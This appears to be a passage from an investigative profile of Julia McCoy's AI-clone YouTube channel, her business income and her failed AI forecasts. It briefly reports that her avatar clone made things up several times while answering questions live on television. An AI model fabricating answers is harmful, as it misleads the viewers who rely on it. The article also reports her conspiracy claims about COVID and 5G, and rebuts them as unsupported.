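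### Illness and the origin story

According to First Movers' homepage, McCoy fell ill with long COVID in 2025 and, while bedridden, trained a clone to save her business. HeyGen's customer story also places the illness before the clone.

But McCoy told Povolni that she launched the clone in December 2024, while she was testing avatar software, and that her health collapsed afterwards. Other evidence fits the earlier date. HeyGen says her first clone video was about o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024. In her May 2025 newsletter *massive R&D AI Labs update*, McCoy says her health began to fail in "January 2024". This must be a slip for 2025, because she describes the next few months as leading up to the week of the newsletter.

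At the time, she gave a different reason for using the clone. According to her podcast notes for 14 March 2025, her "digital twin" was presenting while McCoy herself built First Movers. She may not have wanted to discuss her health yet.

Illness does explain why she kept the clone. In the first video, the clone appeared at the start and in the middle, and McCoy came on at the end to reveal what she had done. HeyGen reports that the video got 3.8 times her usual views and an average viewing time of eight minutes. Some of that was due to surprise, since McCoy says people went back to watch again. When the clone replaced her the following month, viewers complained that they missed the real Julia. McCoy said the channel lost "so many subscribers", but gave no number. HeyGen, which sells the software, doesn't mention this loss. McCoy said she would probably have dropped the clone if she had been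 well enough to film.

The channel began to recover in July 2025. McCoy thinks people had got used to the clone. Her appearance with it on *Dr. Phil Primetime* may also have helped. The episode aired on 30 June, according to a programme listing, Melhores Séries' *AI Is Coming For You* (2025). The clone answered questions live and made things up several times. The listing calls McCoy "Dr. Julia McCoy", but she dropped out of college, and the clone's name appears to be a joke about the doctor in *Star Trek*.

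By early 2026 the channel had about 250,000 subscribers and 2 million views a month. CreatorDB counted 301,000 subscribers on 29 June 2026, a gain of 28,000 in 90 days. CreatorDB also lists a gain of 28,000 for the whole previous year, which doesn't fit the other counts, so its data can't show how deep the 2025 slump was.

### Was it the first?

First Movers says McCoy was the first person to win a real YouTube following with an AI clone. Her biography on AbeBooks says she was the first YouTuber to clone herself publicly. The introduction that Claude wrote for Povolni's podcast makes a weaker claim, that hers was "one of the world's first" AI clone channels.

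Others had done much of this before. In March 2023, 21 months before McCoy, Mishra (2023) described essentially the same method in *Using AI to digitally clone myself (AKA creating a Puny-Punya)*. He made a video to greet the people at a meeting he was going to miss. ChatGPT wrote the script, ElevenLabs copied his voice from two or three minutes of reading, and a third program animated his photograph.

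Jordi Van Den Bussche, a gaming YouTuber known as Kwebbelkop with more than 15 million subscribers, had an AI replacement that Kotaku Australia describes as modelled to look, sound and act like him. It was due to publish four videos a week from August 2023, according to Tubefilter's *The gaming star who’s turning himself into a VTuber* (2023). The replacement was a VTuber, a YouTuber who appears as an animated character, so it was a less realistic double than McCoy's.

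Another influencer, Caryn Marjorie, released a clone that year. Fans paid $1 a minute to chat with it and spent $70,000 in the first week. Marjorie shut it down within eight months because users had become sexually aggressive, according to The Conversation's *An influencer’s AI clone started offering fans mind-blowing sexual experiences*.

McCoy may still have had the first realistic clone to front a YouTube channel with over 100,000 subscribers, as the blurb for her latest book says. Even then, the clone started with subscribers McCoy had already attracted, including the viewers who later missed seeing her.

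### What the channel sells

McCoy gave Povolni unusually detailed income figures for early 2026. She said she was about halfway to a goal of $500,000 a month, which would put the monthly total near $250,000. The consulting figure below is that total minus the other figures.

| Source | Income per month |
|---|---|
| YouTube advertising | $9,000–15,000 |
| Sponsorship | $30,000–40,000 |
| AI Labs membership | about $100,000 |
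| Consulting | $95,000–111,000, if the total was $250,000 |

Advertising and sponsorship together bring in at most 22% of this. The channel gets 2 million views a month, for which YouTube pays her $4.50–7.50 per thousand, while AI Labs earns about $50 per thousand. The channel is therefore mainly a way to find customers for the courses and consulting, much as the Express Writers blog was for the agency.

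The clone also demonstrates a skill McCoy sells. *Clone to Scale*, the course members rate highest, teaches them to clone themselves. One member, Sid Peddinti, says in a testimonial that he saw McCoy's clone, joined, and made over 60 videos with his own. McCoy says open disclosure makes cloning acceptable, yet First Movers advertises the course with the line "Your audience won't know an AI wrote it."

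Companies pitch sponsorships to her about 20 times a week, and she says she turns down 19 out of 20 because she wouldn't recommend the tools. That leaves about four deals a month at $7,000–9,000 each. Viewers still have reason to consider sponsorship when weighing the channel's recommendations, since the livestream included a recommendation for Abacus, an AI platform, and CreatorDB lists Abacus.AI among the channel's sponsors.

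AI Labs is a monthly membership with courses, live training and a private community. McCoy announced that it would open on 22 May 2025, with 1,597 people on the waiting list. The first 50 members would pay $150 a month for life, and later members $297. She valued the package at $15,000 a month by adding up list prices she had set herself. That total included $4,000 for a certification course, which members would not need to buy every month.

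By early 2026 the price was $250. McCoy told Povolni she had 400 students, which at that price comes to the $100,000 a month she reported. The original waiting list had four times as many people.

The company's homepage, however, advertises a "3,000+ community". The AI Labs sales page explains most of the gap, since it lists more than 500 active members and more than 3,000 students across McCoy's "training programs". The larger number must include people who have left, and may also include the 1,800 students she says she taught at Content Hacker.

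The consulting side builds AI systems for individual businesses. In the newsletter *the M.O.V.E.R.S. mentality*, McCoy explains how a project starts. A consultant asks how the team already uses AI, looks for work worth automating and estimates the return. The client then gets a plan that begins with quick wins in the first 30 days. They can either build the system with coaching or pay First Movers to do it. Prices began at $10,000. By early 2026, the company was offering a $25,000 marketing package, and McCoy mentioned projects worth $60,000.

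She admitted that it took 16 months to get this service right. First Movers also built sales chatbots, but they couldn't close expensive deals because, as she put it, "people want people". So she hired salespeople. The company says on its homepage that most clients go from working 80 hours a week to 10, but it gives no data. That would be remarkable, and I wouldn't rely on it without seeing how many clients the company asked.

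The revenue claims in her marketing need similar care. The livestream's title says "$1.2M in 11 months", while its description says the business went from nothing to $100,000 a month. Taking $1.2 million in 11 months would have required an average of $109,000 a month from the start. The $1.2 million is more likely the best month multiplied by 12. The AI Labs sales page says that McCoy reached $100,000 a month "with two people", but in the livestream she introduced three colleagues and described a team of just under ten. In June 2026 the homepage gave the business's income as $200,000 a month, less than the $250,000 she had implied in February, though consulting income can vary a lot from month to month.

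### Forecasts and deadlines

McCoy made most of her dated forecasts in early 2025, on her own channel and on *Leaders of AI*, a podcast she hosted with David Shapiro, a commentator on AI and automation. The podcast had reached 12 episodes by February 2025, with guests such as Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. The forecasts below are worded mainly as in the episode notes, which are advertisements and may be bolder than what she said on air.

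Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that goes well beyond that. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work.

| Made in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Mass deployment of robots in 2026 | McCoy later pointed to factories in 2027 |
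| February 2025 | All administrative jobs could vanish by 2026 | Wrong |
| February 2025 | AI will "obliterate" office work in 2025–2027 | A year left, and far from happening |
| February 2025 | AGI by 2027 or sooner; superintelligence in 2027 | Open |
| March 2025 | Human resources and administrative roles gone by 2025 | Wrong |
| Undated interview | US basic income highly likely by 2035 | Open |

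Her forecast about administrative jobs was her most specific, and she has admitted that it failed. She told Povolni that she had expected most of them to go in 2025 and "that's not happened". She blamed slow adoption, citing McKinsey for the claim that only 1–8% of businesses use AI maturely, and said that getting people to adapt would probably take decades. This explanation is sensible, but if adaptation takes decades, it also undermines her other deadlines, including her forecast that office work will disappear by the end of 2027.

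The technology wasn't ready either. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects, and the best agent matched a human professional on only 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. McCoy was right that agents would improve quickly, and for some computer work her 2027 deadline looks less absurd than her 2025 one did.

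Jobs have changed much more slowly. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies attributed to AI, a small number in a workforce of over 160 million. Goldman does see AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design and customer service. That is closer to McCoy's more modest 2026 forecast that many marketing jobs would disappear or become AI-assisted.

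McCoy's dates for AGI changed within weeks. McCoy (2025), in *AI, AGI & The Future of Work*, described AGI as "today's reality" on 20 February and five days later reported that experts expected it by 2027 or sooner. By 8 March, she suggested it was only months away. Taken together, the three claims are hard to prove wrong. The 2027 date is still a serious forecast. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance that a minimal form of AGI would arrive before 2028, according to Digg.

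McCoy and Shapiro (2025) predicted mass deployment of robots in 2026, and in her own notes for February, McCoy promised $2,000 utility robots that year. When she spoke to Povolni, she expected "more and more" robots in factories in 2027. She also seemed to say that the robot maker Figure was shipping 100,000 of them to BMW that week, which would have put large numbers of robots in factories before 2027.

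In *Julia McCoy Podcast*, Dylan Curious records McCoy's basic income forecast and her forecast of a 90% chance that the US government would adopt an AI system to recommend policies "within the coming years". The second forecast is hard to score because it has no date. In March 2025, she called President Trump's order to create a national wealth fund the first step towards basic income, because the fund could invest in AI and share the profits. A year later, she still expected some form of basic income but feared it would come with digital identity cards and total surveillance.

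### "Not really an AGI utopian anymore"

That was part of a wider change in her view of AI. McCoy told Povolni that two years earlier she had believed AI would save humanity and bring a "golden utopia". Now she was "not really an AGI utopian anymore", and thought people should ask whether AI could one day be dangerous. She advised people to learn AI, earn as much as possible, and then get out if it ever became conscious and able to harm people.

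She credits her illness with changing her mind, but her public message changed much later. On *Dr. Phil* in June 2025, months after she fell ill, she and the clone argued that AI was nothing to fear. Another guest, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, said that human survival depended on safety measures. In August, Natural 20's *From Cult Survivor to AI Creator* still reported that she believed AGI would bring abundance.

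Her book *Fluid: The Adaptability Code* followed on 30 October. According to its description on eReaderIQ, a site that tracks ebook prices, her clone wrote its 142 pages. The book presents AI as humanity's chance to escape scarcity, and fear as the main thing holding people back. It includes a 48-hour plan for getting started and advice on preparing for jobs that don't exist yet. McCoy told Povolni that she could now produce a book with Claude in five hours, whereas she had spent a month turning her course scripts into her second book.

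She had sometimes expressed worry before 2026. In her notes for March 2025, she warned about AI surveillance and said the transition to a world without work terrified her. She also told Povolni that most of her YouTube viewers didn't yet know her views had changed, because she was introducing her new views slowly.

Her new outlook rests partly on claims that COVID-19 was a bioweapon in a plan to depopulate the world, and that electromagnetic fields from computers, 5G and data centres seriously threaten health. The evidence doesn't support these claims, and whether advanced AI could be dangerous doesn't depend on them.

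She now discusses health on a separate channel, Quantum Healing Mysteries, which she started because talk of "quantum healing" confused her AI audience. The channel makes little money, but she told Povolni that she spent all her time on it. A few minutes later, she said that customers were more willing to buy from First Movers because the clone freed her to focus on them.

In June 2026, CreatorDB still described First Movers as a programme for people who want to lead in what McCoy calls "humanity's greatest age of abundance".
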